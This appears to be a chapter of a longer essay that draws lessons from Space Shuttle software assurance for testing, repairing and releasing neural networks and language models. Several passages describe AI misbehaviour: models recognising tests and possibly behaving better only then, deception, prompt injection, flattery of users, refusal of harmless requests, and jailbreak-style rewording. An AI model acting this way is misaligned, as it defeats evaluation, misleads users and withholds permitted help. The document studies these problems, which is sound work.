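A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year. To have a 95 percent chance of lasting another year, it would need to have run for 19 years without failing. A test of any practical length can't convince someone that a program fails only once in a billion hours unless they nearly believed it already, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

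### Confidence from the process

The Shuttle programme got that other evidence from the measurements it kept of its own process, which the National Research Council thought had to be the basis for confidence. IBM recorded every fault found at any stage, including those found by reading the code before a release was built, and could use the record to predict how many faults the next release would contain.

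Such a record is a sensible reason to expect few errors, but a weaker reason to expect low risk. The prediction treats the failure rate as proportional to the number of faults per line. The seven dangerous errors described earlier had estimated chances ranging from 1 in 6 to 1 in 100,000, so two releases with one such error each could differ greatly in risk. Civil aviation has accepted a similar limitation. Pai notes that its guidelines for conventional software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require a more rigorous process where a failure would do more harm.

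Some of this history applies to a learned component. A company can record how often its staff mislabel images, or how many bugs reviewers find in its training program, and expect similar numbers next time if the staff and methods stay the same. It is less clear that a training method that has produced good networks will produce another good one.

A team can test this by training many networks on the same data from different random starting weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) reports tests of this kind. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary test data but differed much more under unfamiliar conditions, such as images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. So the history of a training method can predict the next network's ordinary test score quite well but help little in predicting its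 behavior under changed conditions, which are mostly what engineers need the extra evidence for.

The number of training runs also matters. If 20 networks in a row turn out well, the chance that the next is bad could still be as high as 14 percent. For the neural engine monitor, a team could train 3,000 networks in perhaps a day and lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, if it had a good way to identify bad ones. A perception network takes much longer to train, but a well-funded team could manage dozens.

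Developers of general-purpose models have no comparable series. A large training run is too expensive to repeat just to measure how much the results vary, and developers usually change the data, the model size and the training method from one model to the next. An average Shuttle release changed about a tenth of the code, and the people responsible knew which parts had changed. A new general-purpose model can resemble its predecessor in most respects, but its developers have to test it to find that out.

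### Where learned components are easier to test

A frozen network can be far easier to run than PASS was, because it needs no cockpit or synchronised flight computers. A team can run as many copies as it can afford. An ordinary computer could evaluate the engine monitor on a billion simulated starts in minutes, whereas Orr needed weeks for one calibration.

Collecting a billion starts that resemble real ones is the difficult part. Each trial has to be a new case because, as Pai points out, a frozen network of this kind always gives the same output for the same input, so repeating an input adds no information.

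Pai's sign detector shows how quickly the need for data grows, even though the network's own target is modest. To meet the safety objective, the network may miss at most 12.4 percent of the individual images of "no entry" signs. Pai requires it to miss no more than 10 percent in testing, and wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test result differs from the true rate by more than half of that margin. A standard formula gives the number of images needed:

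$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon = 0.012$ is the allowed difference and $\delta = 0.001$ is the chance of exceeding it. The answer is 26,393. Pai describes this as a pessimistic figure, and other statistical methods may need fewer images.

The trials must be independent, though, and successive frames of the same sign are not. If the team cautiously counts each approach to a sign as one trial, at two signs per flight it needs recordings from more than 13,000 flights, which is a lot of work for a minor warning system.

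### When the tests do not match real use

The calculations so far assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of real situations are of a kind that the tests leave out, and that the component fails in all of them. After $n$ successful tests, its real failure rate could still be about

$$q + \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $q$ is 1 in 1,000, a billion more tests of the same kind cannot bring the bound below 1 in 1,000. This is the main problem with distribution shift. Three billion simulated starts with the engine armed early would provide no evidence about the late-armed start that surprised Apollo's programmers. The value of $q$ can also change after release, for example when an airport replaces its signs or a city replaces its buses. Pai therefore wants any claim about a failure rate to cover only a period in which the mix of inputs will stay the same.

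Conventional software can fail in this way too. In March 1987 a crew training for a later Shuttle flight found an error in the guidance software for an abort landing across the Atlantic. Programmers had introduced it for the fifth flight, in 1982, but the constants NASA supplied for each mission had kept the faulty code from running. New constants let it run, and the error would have occurred every time the crew flew that abort. Engineers could at least read the code and see which constants mattered. With a network, they might know that the inputs had changed without knowing whether the change was important.

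The statistics also hold only if nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. An aircraft whose software fails on one input in a billion may never encounter that input by chance, but an attacker who discovers it can supply it every time. The Shuttle's testers could mostly ignore this, since the crew wanted the software to work. Someone seeking dangerous instructions from a language model can reword the request hundreds of times and share any wording that works. Against such a person, the average failure rate matters less than how long it takes to find a failure.

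A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only then. People had written those instructions on purpose, and an inspector with the code could have found them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, because its training text includes many descriptions of them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested.

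Such a remark does not prove that the model would behave worse in ordinary use. But if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the tests cover none of its real use, so $q$ in the formula above would be 1 and the number of successful tests would be irrelevant. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, and they can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. Neither method can completely rule out the problem before release.

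### Driverless cars and general-purpose models

Driverless cars are probably the most favorable case for gathering statistical evidence about a system that relies on learned components. Their job is narrower than a general assistant's, they operate in areas the company has chosen, and a crash usually leaves a record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles with no one at the wheel. Its researchers had already compared the first 57 million miles with human driving in the same places and found that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes.

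Injuries are common enough for such a comparison, but deaths are so rare that the mileage is much weaker evidence about them. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no worse than that. Its software and its choice of roads would also have to stay much the same throughout. The mileage also comes from cars already on public roads, so it could not have justified the decision to let the first one drive without a person.

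It is hard to define a single trial for a general-purpose model. A developer can measure how often a model completes the tasks in a test set, but the 3/n bound then applies only to tasks like those, and users will bring others. An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are confined to particular tasks. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks through a series of steps, succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts. It might always fail on the same tenth of the tasks and succeed on the rest, in which case users can learn what to avoid. Or it might have a 90 percent chance of success on every task each time, in which case it has only a 35 percent chance of completing the same task ten times in a row. Testers have to repeat each task to find out which is true, because these models often give different outputs for the same request.

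Long tasks require much higher reliability at each step. If an agent makes an uncorrected mistake in 1 percent of its steps, independently of one another, it completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better, so developers need to measure whole tasks rather than multiply the results for single steps.

### When the test itself is faulty

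All of this evidence depends on the equipment that runs the tests, which is why the Shuttle's ground software took so much work. Tomayko writes that in the mid-1970s IBM had as many people working on software for the development laboratory as on PASS.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Audits in 2026 found many broken tasks in widely used benchmarks, including some whose scoring rejected correct answers. Broken tasks matter more as models improve. If the scoring rejects every correct answer on 5 percent of tasks, a perfect model scores 95 percent, and the score alone cannot show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

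Engineers can find tasks that reject correct answers by examining every apparent failure, as the Shuttle's engineers investigated each result that differed from their prediction. Tasks that accept wrong answers are harder to find because few people investigate a pass. The Shuttle's testers had the same difficulty with the invalid actuator number, because the warning on the screen looked right.

Developers also discovered in 2026 that some test environments they believed were isolated had been mistakenly connected to real systems, so a model's actions during a test could affect people outside it. A mistake in the Shuttle's integration laboratory could give a misleading result, but the laboratory's orbiter had no wings or engines and could not fly. An agent that can write programs and use a network may do real damage before anyone has decided whether to release it.

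The Shuttle's methods apply almost unchanged to one part of testing a general-purpose model, the barrier around the test environment, because that barrier is conventional software and hardware. A team can specify that messages may leave only for a short list of addresses, inspect the code and settings that enforce this, and try to break through the barrier before putting a model inside.

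## Tracing errors to their causes

When somebody found an error in PASS, correcting the code was only the start of the work. The National Research Council sets out the rule that the team followed for every fault:

1. Remove the fault.
2. Identify its root cause.
3. Repair the weakness in the process that let the fault escape earlier detection.
4. Search the rest of the product for similar faults.

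The PASS team could do more than correct each fault because its records also showed how long the fault had been in the code and why nobody had noticed it.

### The lock-up of September 1981

For example, the team applied the rule after the crew simulation in which all four primary computers froze. The fault was in a routine called the interconnect, which opened and closed valves during some aborts so that the Shuttle's small steering jets could burn propellant from the tanks of its larger manoeuvring engines. The routine needed several passes to finish, and a case number selected which part of it ran.

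Orr explains why restarting this routine too early froze the computers. The interconnect's setup had not finished, so the case number no longer matched any part of the routine. Nothing checked for this, and the computer jumped into unrelated code that happened to turn on an overflow alarm PASS normally kept off. The operating system logged the alarm, restored the previous state, found the alarm still on and logged it again. It repeated this every 345 microseconds and did nothing else until the crew switched to the backup computer.

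A programmer could prevent a repeat by resetting the case number at every start and rejecting invalid numbers. But the underlying mistake was assuming that a routine, once started, would finish undisturbed, and programmers could have made it anywhere. The team therefore drew up questions for all code that needed more than one pass. What happens if a value that should stay constant changes halfway through? What if the activity restarts before it has finished, or stops early? These questions were used to audit PASS around the time of the second flight, and the team later added them to its code inspections.

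In March 1986 IBM found another potentially fatal error in the interconnect. The routine moved the valves in one order if the Shuttle could still reach a runway and in another if it probably could not. If a second engine failed during the first 1.5 seconds, the type of abort changed while the valves were moving. The jets could then fire without propellant, the computers would stop using them, and the Shuttle could no longer control its roll on its one remaining engine. One of the audit's questions was about this kind of error, in which a value changes while a routine is running.

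Orr's notes admit that the auditors should have found this error. The team suspected that someone had examined the right variable in 1981 and explained the problem away, because the requirements for the two types of abort were so confusing that the dangerous sequence looked impossible. Simulators rarely ran such aborts, so the error stayed in PASS for more than 20 further flights. (Orr's summary credits verification testing with the discovery, while his detailed notes credit a review of code for the upgraded computers.)

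The programme rewrote the requirements for changing from one type of abort to the other, apparently in response to this error. The new code contained another potentially fatal error, which the integration laboratory found in September 1987. Seven months later, an audit of variables shared between processes exposed one more. Both were found before they could fly. Of the 15 dangerous errors that Orr describes individually, five involved the interconnect.

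The rule worked well for turning one error into a list of places to look, because "code that needs several passes" is clear enough for people to find every example. But someone then had to decide whether the dangerous sequence could happen in each place, and that judgement could be no better than the requirements it was based on. In hindsight, the team might also have done well to distrust everything about the interconnect, not only how it restarted.

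### Removing a fault that has no location

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses a man in a wheelchair on a crossing. The engineers have no faulty line of code to correct, so they will probably collect more pictures of wheelchair users and retrain the network. This may well work, but it can also change the network's output for pictures without wheelchairs.

Repeated training runs by D'Amour and colleagues indicate how large these changes can be. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. All 50 were right about 76 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, yet pairs of them disagreed, on average, on 16 percent of the test pictures. A team that retrained such a classifier from scratch could therefore expect about one answer in six to change, even if it changed only the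 seed.

Starting from existing weights probably reduces disagreement between classifiers. In the same study, 30 larger classifiers that started from the same pretrained weights disagreed on only 6 percent of the pictures, but they were also more accurate, which leaves less room for disagreement.

Small changes to the data can spread through a learned component too. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, training may alter how the model uses all the others. Suppose a program estimates an aircraft's speed as a weighted average of two sensor readings, and training chooses the weights. If the sensors' errors are independent and have typical sizes $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best weight for the first sensor is

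$$w_1=\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}.$$

When both sensors are equally accurate, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the first sensor's errors double in size, its weight falls to 0.2 and the second's rises to 0.8. The second sensor hasn't changed, but a 10-knot error in its reading now shifts the estimate by 8 knots instead of 5.

Engineers can look for such side effects by running the old and new networks on the same inputs and examining every answer that changed. For the neural engine monitor, they can also compare the new network with the coded rule and repeat any proofs, so a harmful change would be hard to miss. For the pedestrian detector, they can check only the pictures they have. For a general-purpose model, they may not think of the right comparison, as happened in 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

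Some researchers have tried to avoid retraining by editing selected weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced particular facts to certain layers of a language model, and changed weights there to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) later found that the layer to which a fact is traced is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. So although such an edit looks much like correcting a line of code, its success does not confirm that anyone has found where the model stores the fact, which makes its side effects hard to predict.

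### Finding the cause

When the detector misses wheelchair users, the cause may be the training data, the objective, the random seed or some combination of these. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations that need different repairs.

Some errors come from misleading patterns in the training data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training pictures, so any network that learned those pictures well would probably use them.

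Errors can also arise because the training data don't fully determine what a model learns. When D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 classifiers on heavily pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to about 20 percent, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 percentage points, more than 20 times its value on ordinary pictures. If one classifier did unusually badly, its random seed was part of the cause.

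The pedestrian detector's team could therefore look for the cause by training a dozen copies with different random seeds. If all of them miss wheelchair users, the data or the objective is probably the cause. If only four do, the training data do not determine whether a copy makes this error, and the team can choose among the copies by testing them on wheelchair users. Few developers could afford to train a dozen copies of a large general-purpose model.

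To trace an error back to particular training examples, a team could in principle remove each example in turn and retrain, but this would take a million training runs for a million pictures. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, popularised a way of estimating the result without retraining. Let $L(x)$ be the network's loss, or error score, on the picture it got wrong, and $L(z)$ its loss on a training example $z$. The effect on $L(x)$ of giving $z$ slightly more importance in training is approximately

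$$-\nabla L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Each $\nabla$ is the list of slopes that show how a loss changes with each weight, and $H$ describes how the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights change. A large positive value means the example pushed the network towards its mistake. Koh and Liang used the method to find mislabelled examples, which a team can correct.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the estimates to language models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that the influence on a typical output was spread over many passages of training text. An engineer could use the Shuttle's records to trace an error to one line of code and the change that introduced it. For a language model, even a perfect version of this method would often produce a list of thousands of passages,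 each contributing slightly to the error.

The method also ranks only examples in the training data. If the detector fails because the data contain almost no wheelchair users, no ranking of the pictures will directly reveal this gap.

### Repairing the process and searching for similar faults

Repairing the process is the part of the Shuttle rule that needs the least change. The team can ask why its tests did not include wheelchair users, add them to the description of the operating domain, and keep a set of pictures of them for testing every later version. If the labellers had marked wheelchairs as vehicles, the team can correct the labelling guide and check the older labels. If the random seed contributed to the error, the team can require that several copies be trained and each tested under difficult conditions.

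The search for similar faults is much harder, because the network may not group pictures the way people do. The engineers might test the detector on people with mobility scooters, pushchairs or crutches, since those cases seem similar to a person. But if the detector has trouble with anyone whose head is low in the picture, the team should be testing it on children. Interpretability might suggest what the missed cases have in common, but it can't supply a complete list of them. The Shuttle's auditors had a complete list of places to examine, even though they misjudged one of them.

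### Ten failures repaired by automated researchers

The strongest evidence that developers can repair general-purpose models without locating a fault comes from repairs made by AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is processing (prompt injection).

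For each kind of failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights for about 30 minutes, and used the score to plan their next attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If a model scored $s_0$ before the repair and $s$ afterwards, and a perfect score was 1, the repair had closed a fraction

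$$c=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. Closing 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore earned an overall score of zero, where an ordinary average would have given 53 percent. This discouraged repairs that worked on only one test.

The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected repairs carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The repaired models also did better than the untrained ones in almost all of a separate set of tests, in which another AI system invented new situations and conversed with the model. In an early trial on a much more capable model, an agent working on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 closed 65 percent of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, while the version Anthropic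 released closed 72 percent.

This is good evidence that the repairs affected more than the examples used to develop them. But most of them made the failures less common or less severe without eliminating them. In the invented conversations, where 10 was the worst possible score, prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. Chen and colleagues also chose the unseen benchmarks to test the same mechanism in new settings. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and they tested their repair for deception only on lying under pressure.

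The repairs generalised much less when the agents had only one benchmark to work with. In one such run, the best method closed 71 percent of the gap on its own prompt injection benchmark. On two others, it closed the gap by 2 percent and widened it by 12 percent. The Shuttle team could remove a fault and then look for similar ones, but developers of a language model seem to need a varied set of similar failures before they start, or they may repair only the examples they have.

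Knowing the cause of a failure mattered less than one might expect. The agents studied published explanations of each failure, but nobody had to establish why a particular model behaved as it did. In a separate experiment on agreeing with users' false beliefs, agents that could change only the training data, not the objective, closed at most 6 percent of the gap, while agents that could use any method closed 26 percent. More data alone would have been a poor repair in that experiment, but this doesn't show that the original objective caused the failure. Chen and colleagues also ran each version of the experiment only once.

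Side effects were easier to overlook. A method failed the check on general ability only if its score on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following was below the original model's by more than chance would likely explain. The instruction-following score fell in all ten final repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every repair passed. With only 200 questions, the check could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops but probably not a drop in all ten repairs.

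Chen and colleagues measured another side effect more closely when they had agents repair ten kinds of failure at once in two larger models. Repairing one kind did not measurably worsen the others, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of "Changing Anything Changes Everything". But the models that scored best on safety also refused more harmless requests. In the smaller model, the best repair that passed every check scored 22. Another scored 48 but failed because the model refused too many harmless requests. The researchers caught this because they had decided beforehand to measure such refusals.

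The agents also started with failures that people had already recognised and built benchmarks for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such clear tests. Agents could then produce convincing work with a serious error that neither they nor their human reviewers notice, and everyone would wrongly believe the model was safe. Something similar may have happened in the Shuttle's 1981 audit, if someone did look at the right variable and decide it was harmless.

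## Freezing and releasing software and models

Users get a repair only when somebody replaces their current version, and the replacement can cause problems even if the repair is good. Somebody might install the wrong file, or combine the repaired part with data that suited only the old one. The Shuttle programme put a great deal of work into this step. Developers of learned components could copy much of that work, but they would have to control more than the weights file.

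A baseline is an approved, recorded version that only a formal decision can change. A release is a version handed over for use. A freeze is the point after which only specially approved changes can enter a release, and a patch is a small correction to a version already built. For Apollo's engine monitor, the baseline would have included the grace period as well as the code. But a decision about a valve made the grace period too short, and the programmers never heard about that decision. One purpose of a change board is to tell everyone affected about such decisions.

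### One change through the Shuttle system

Suppose a flight controller in the early 1990s wanted PASS to warn the crew when a valve failed to close. Under NASA's 1991 rules, which the National Research Council reprinted, engineers first determined whether the Shuttle needed the change. If it did, a sponsor wrote a change request and defended it before the Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board, which met weekly and gave the safety office a vote. IBM estimated how much memory and staff time the change would take. The board considered the change as part of a package with a common goal, such as making more kinds of abort survivable. A higher board for the whole Shuttle programme approved the final list of changes.

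The change then became part of an operational increment. The rules imply roughly this timetable for the first flight of a new increment:

| Time before flight | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 months | Engineers and the boards start choosing the changes |
| 25 months | The boards approve the contents and the schedule |
| 17 months | Every approved change is in the code, and performance testing of the whole release begins |
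| 9 months | IBM delivers the release to NASA |
| 161 days | A contractor first adds the data for a particular flight |
| 77 days | The contractor builds the final version for that flight |
| 3 weeks | NASA reviews all open software problems |
| 5 days | Two contractors compare the tapes on board with their own copies |

Since a new increment came out about once a year, two or three were in progress at any time. Each normally started as a copy of the previous one, taken at the 17-month point, when much of the testing remained, so an error could pass into the next release before anyone had found it. The testing did not get much shorter later on. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* reports that a typical change spent about nine months in the contractor's simulators and another six in a NASA laboratory.

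After delivery, a separate operations contractor combined the release with the data and late corrections for a given flight. IBM independently built the same flight version, compared the two copies bit by bit, and reported any unexpected difference. After an incident with a software load for STS-29, a 1989 flight, NASA tightened this process by requiring a statement that the comparison was successful before anyone could release flight software.

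The comparison would reveal that a contractor had used an old file or left out a correction, but not that the material both groups started from contained an error. The companies that developed the flight software also supplied the tools for building it, so a fault in a shared tool, like the compiler bug of June 1983, could have produced two identical wrong copies. The last comparison, five days before launch, covered the tapes from which the flight computers would load their programs. NASA would not authorise the flight until every difference had been explained.

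### Flying with known errors

The weekly board could also grant a waiver to accept an error for flight, right up to launch. Orr lists the severity grades that guided these decisions. Programmers had to fix all errors of severity 1 and all errors of severity 2, which could stop the crew from completing the mission. Errors of severity 3 were visible to the crew but had little effect or an easy workaround. The board usually waived these and issued a note with instructions for the crew. The two lowest grades covered trivial departures from the requirements and problems that only mattered for maintenance.

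Another grade, 1N, covered errors that could destroy the Shuttle, but only in situations that reasonable procedures already ruled out or after more equipment failures than the design had to survive. One example was an error that caused loss of control after four separate failures. An error stayed at severity 1 if the crew would have had to do something unusual to avoid it. The programme's quality statistics counted 1N errors with severity 3, so the 17 potentially fatal errors in Orr's list presumably exclude them.

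To grant a sensible waiver, the board had to know what would trigger the error. PASS records were detailed enough for this. According to the National Research Council's 1996 case study, they included the situations in which each fault could cause a failure, how likely those situations were, and how the user should respond.

A team could write a similar waiver for the airport sign detector. If the detector misses too many signs in fog, the team can forbid its use in fog, and the crew will know when the restriction applies. Developers of general-purpose models also publish known problems, such as that a model sometimes invents references. But they can rarely say which requests will cause this, so users have to check every reference.

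### Late changes and patches

Apollo's software freeze was stricter than any a board could impose, because factory workers wove the program into core rope, which nobody could alter afterwards. However, changing the contents of the computer's small erasable memory could still change what the program did. In 1971, shortly before the Apollo 14 landing, a faulty switch kept signalling the lunar module's computer to abort. Eyles worked out a series of keyboard entries that would make the program ignore the switch, and the astronauts typed them in.

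NASA could rewrite the Shuttle's memory at any time, so its freeze depended on people following rules. For about a year before the first flight, the programme froze the compiled version of PASS and changed it only with machine-language patches. Programmers normally edit the HAL/S source code and recompile it, but to make a patch they overwrite particular instructions in the existing compiled version. If the new instructions need more room than the old ones, the patch can start with a jump to spare memory, where the computer runs the rest before returning.

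A patch leaves everything else in place, so it avoids side effects like the one that broke the antenna handover in OI-33. But machine instructions are much harder to read than HAL/S. The source code also no longer describes the program that flies, so an inspector who reads only the source will miss the patch.

NASA's later practice suggests that it came to accept patches for late corrections but not as a way to develop a release. Under the 1991 rules, changes normally went into a new increment. Patches were allowed after delivery, but they needed the board's approval and the same kinds of verification tests as other changes. Patching was still in use when Wohl (2004) taught *AP-101S Patch Fundamentals*, a course for the people who wrote patches.

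The booster-release error of 1984 shows how useful a patch can be. A hardware test revealed the danger only hours before a planned launch. Programmers wrote a patch, and it worked in tests around the country the same day. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle project office, still delayed the launch another day so that people could look for anything they had missed. Orr traces the error to changes that had accumulated since the first flight. No single change was obviously wrong, but together they altered the timing enough to cause the error. A board that considers changes one at a time can easily approve every change that contributes to such an error.

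Orr individually describes eight dangerous errors that the programme caught before they flew, most of which involved haste or mission data. Four came from changes that programmers made late or on an accelerated schedule, and three involved data for particular missions. The pattern is suggestive, but eight is a small number, and Orr includes some of the late errors only because NASA gave its laboratories early copies of the software. Testers found two of those errors during ordinary verification.

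### Mission data

Freezing the code did not fully determine how PASS would behave, because its behaviour also depended on numbers that NASA replaced for each flight. These described the ascent and descent, the winds, the mass of the payload and the peculiarities of the particular orbiter. NASA sometimes changed them on the day of launch, and they could make correct code behave dangerously. The National Research Council's 1993 review, a detailed outside study of the Shuttle's software process, mentions the numbers in a footnote but says its committee did not consider how NASA chose, controlled or tested them.

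Under NASA's 1991 rules, the weekly board approved changes to mission data, the person responsible for each value checked it before approval and again after the final build, and two contractors tested the finished version with the data for that flight. The rules were partly a response to experience, such as the unit error of 1982, when someone supplied 1.61 for a limit of 0.05 g. That error became possible because programmers had moved the limit from the code into the mission data. An inspector could no longer read the number next to the instruction that used it, so its safety depended on whoever filled it in knowing which units the program expected. Orr considers a failure certain if the crew had dumped fuel in that phase of an abort, and the backup computer would not have saved them.

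A second case followed in March 1983. PASS sent the backup program numbers for the launch-day winds, but four of them were in a different order from the one the backup was written to read. The PASS testers had checked only their own side of the connection. Engineers found the mistake the first time they ran the two programs together.

NASA nevertheless kept changing data on launch day, for a good reason. The Shuttle could not safely fly through every wind, and Harrington, in *Space Shuttle Day-of-Launch Trajectory Design Operations*, explains how engineers adjusted the first part of the ascent to the weather:

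1. Four hours and 50 minutes before launch, staff released a weather balloon. Engineers used its measurements to calculate new tables of steering and throttle commands.
2. A more detailed simulation checked the resulting ascent against limits on the vehicle, including 42 indicators of structural load. An independent team at another site checked it too.
3. About two hours before launch, the engineers froze the tables, and soon afterwards they sent them to the Shuttle.
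4. Staff kept releasing balloons, and the engineers tested the frozen tables against the new winds. If any limit failed in the last assessment, 30 minutes before launch, the Shuttle stayed on the ground.

Staff could fill small gaps in a balloon's data with estimates, but they had to reject any profile missing more than three consecutive points, because the estimates might smooth over a dangerous gust and give a false "go". According to Harrington (2010), launch-day updates could triple the probability of being able to launch. NASA used the method for 66 consecutive launches. By the formula in the section on testing, that record alone shows only that the risk of failure was below about 1 in 22 per launch, so the checks were more important than the run of successes.

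These ascent tables were probably the closest the Shuttle came to releasing a learned component. A computer, not a programmer, produced them from fresh data, and the crew relied on them within hours. NASA could accept such speed because the tables contained only a few kinds of command, engineers knew the limits that the ascent had to respect, and the tables had to work for only one flight, which engineers could simulate. NASA could also cancel the launch. A small network with a narrow job might meet similar conditions, but a general assistant has no single use that its developers could simulate before releasing an update.

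### What a frozen weight file leaves open

A developer can freeze a weight file exactly. A hash is a short code, calculated from the file, that will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file does. The team records the hash of the version it tested and compares it with the hash of the version on the aircraft or server. This works for 57 weights or a trillion, and serves the same purpose as the Shuttle's tape comparison.

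An independent rebuild is harder. A second team could retrain the neural engine monitor from the same records and random seed, on the same type of processor, and expect to get the same 57 weights bit for bit. For a perception network, engineers may have to choose slower calculations to make training repeatable. A large general-purpose model trains on thousands of processors for weeks, and repeating that just to compare files would take as much computing as the original run. If the second team's model performs about as well but isn't identical, it shows that the training method works, but not that the first team's file came from the recorded data and settings.

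Users of a general-purpose model also interact with more than its weights. The company that runs the model usually adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions that precede each conversation. It may filter requests and answers, give the model tools such as web search, and send easy questions to a cheaper model. It also chooses the numerical precision and the software that runs the calculations. All of these can change the answer while the weights stay the same, much as mission data could change what PASS did.

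In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, reported that someone had altered the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review of such changes. A few lines of text were enough to change Grok's behaviour, and altering them without review was like changing the Shuttle's mission data without the board's approval.

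### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Most language models choose their words partly at random. A model gives each possible next word piece a score $z_i$, and the software then picks piece $i$ with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the first wins 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99.9 percent of the time at 0.1. A developer can remove this randomness by always taking the highest score, or make it repeatable by fixing the random seed.

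Even then, a hosted model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, because computers round their results and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then loses the second 0.4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds the total of 100.8 to 101.

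A model's answer involves billions of such additions. Operators save money by processing many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, which can slightly change the sums. If two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

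Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He asked a large open model to talk about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the highest-scoring word piece. The 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 pieces. At the next one, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When he changed the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a test with a smaller model, the repeatable version took about 60 percent longer, though he had not fully optimised it.

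Repeatability is thus possible with extra effort, at least for whoever runs the server. It is much easier for a small network that runs alone on one flight computer and always adds numbers in the same order, but the release then has to cover the processor and compiler as well as the weights. A repeatable model can still be wrong every time, but an engineer can replay a failure exactly, as the Shuttle's testers could, instead of wondering whether it has gone away or just not come up again.

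These ordinary differences rarely matter to users, but mistakes in the same systems can. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made its Claude models worse during August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made this more common, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16 percent of requests to one model. Another fault, a configuration error, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.

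The third fault would have been familiar to a Shuttle programmer. Parts of a calculation used different numerical precision and could produce different results for which word piece was most probable, so engineers had added a workaround. When they later fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, they exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had hidden. The bug appeared only with certain group sizes and settings, which made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic's own tests had not clearly shown the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Repeating the company's original evaluation of the weights could have helped only if it was run on the faulty servers.

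In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about a similar problem in Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes outside the model. It had reduced how much the model reasoned by default, introduced a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write more briefly.

### When the new model is worse

Other bad releases do involve new weights. The ChatGPT update that flattered its users is the best documented, because OpenAI described in two posts how it had approved the release. The company usually trains a candidate, runs it through a set of tests, has experts try it, and offers it to a small share of users to see which version they prefer. This time the test scores looked good and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released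 the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. It thought the cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Shuttle's booster-release error of 1984 also came from accumulated changes, but in that case engineers could trace the timing through the code and identify exactly which two modules conflicted.

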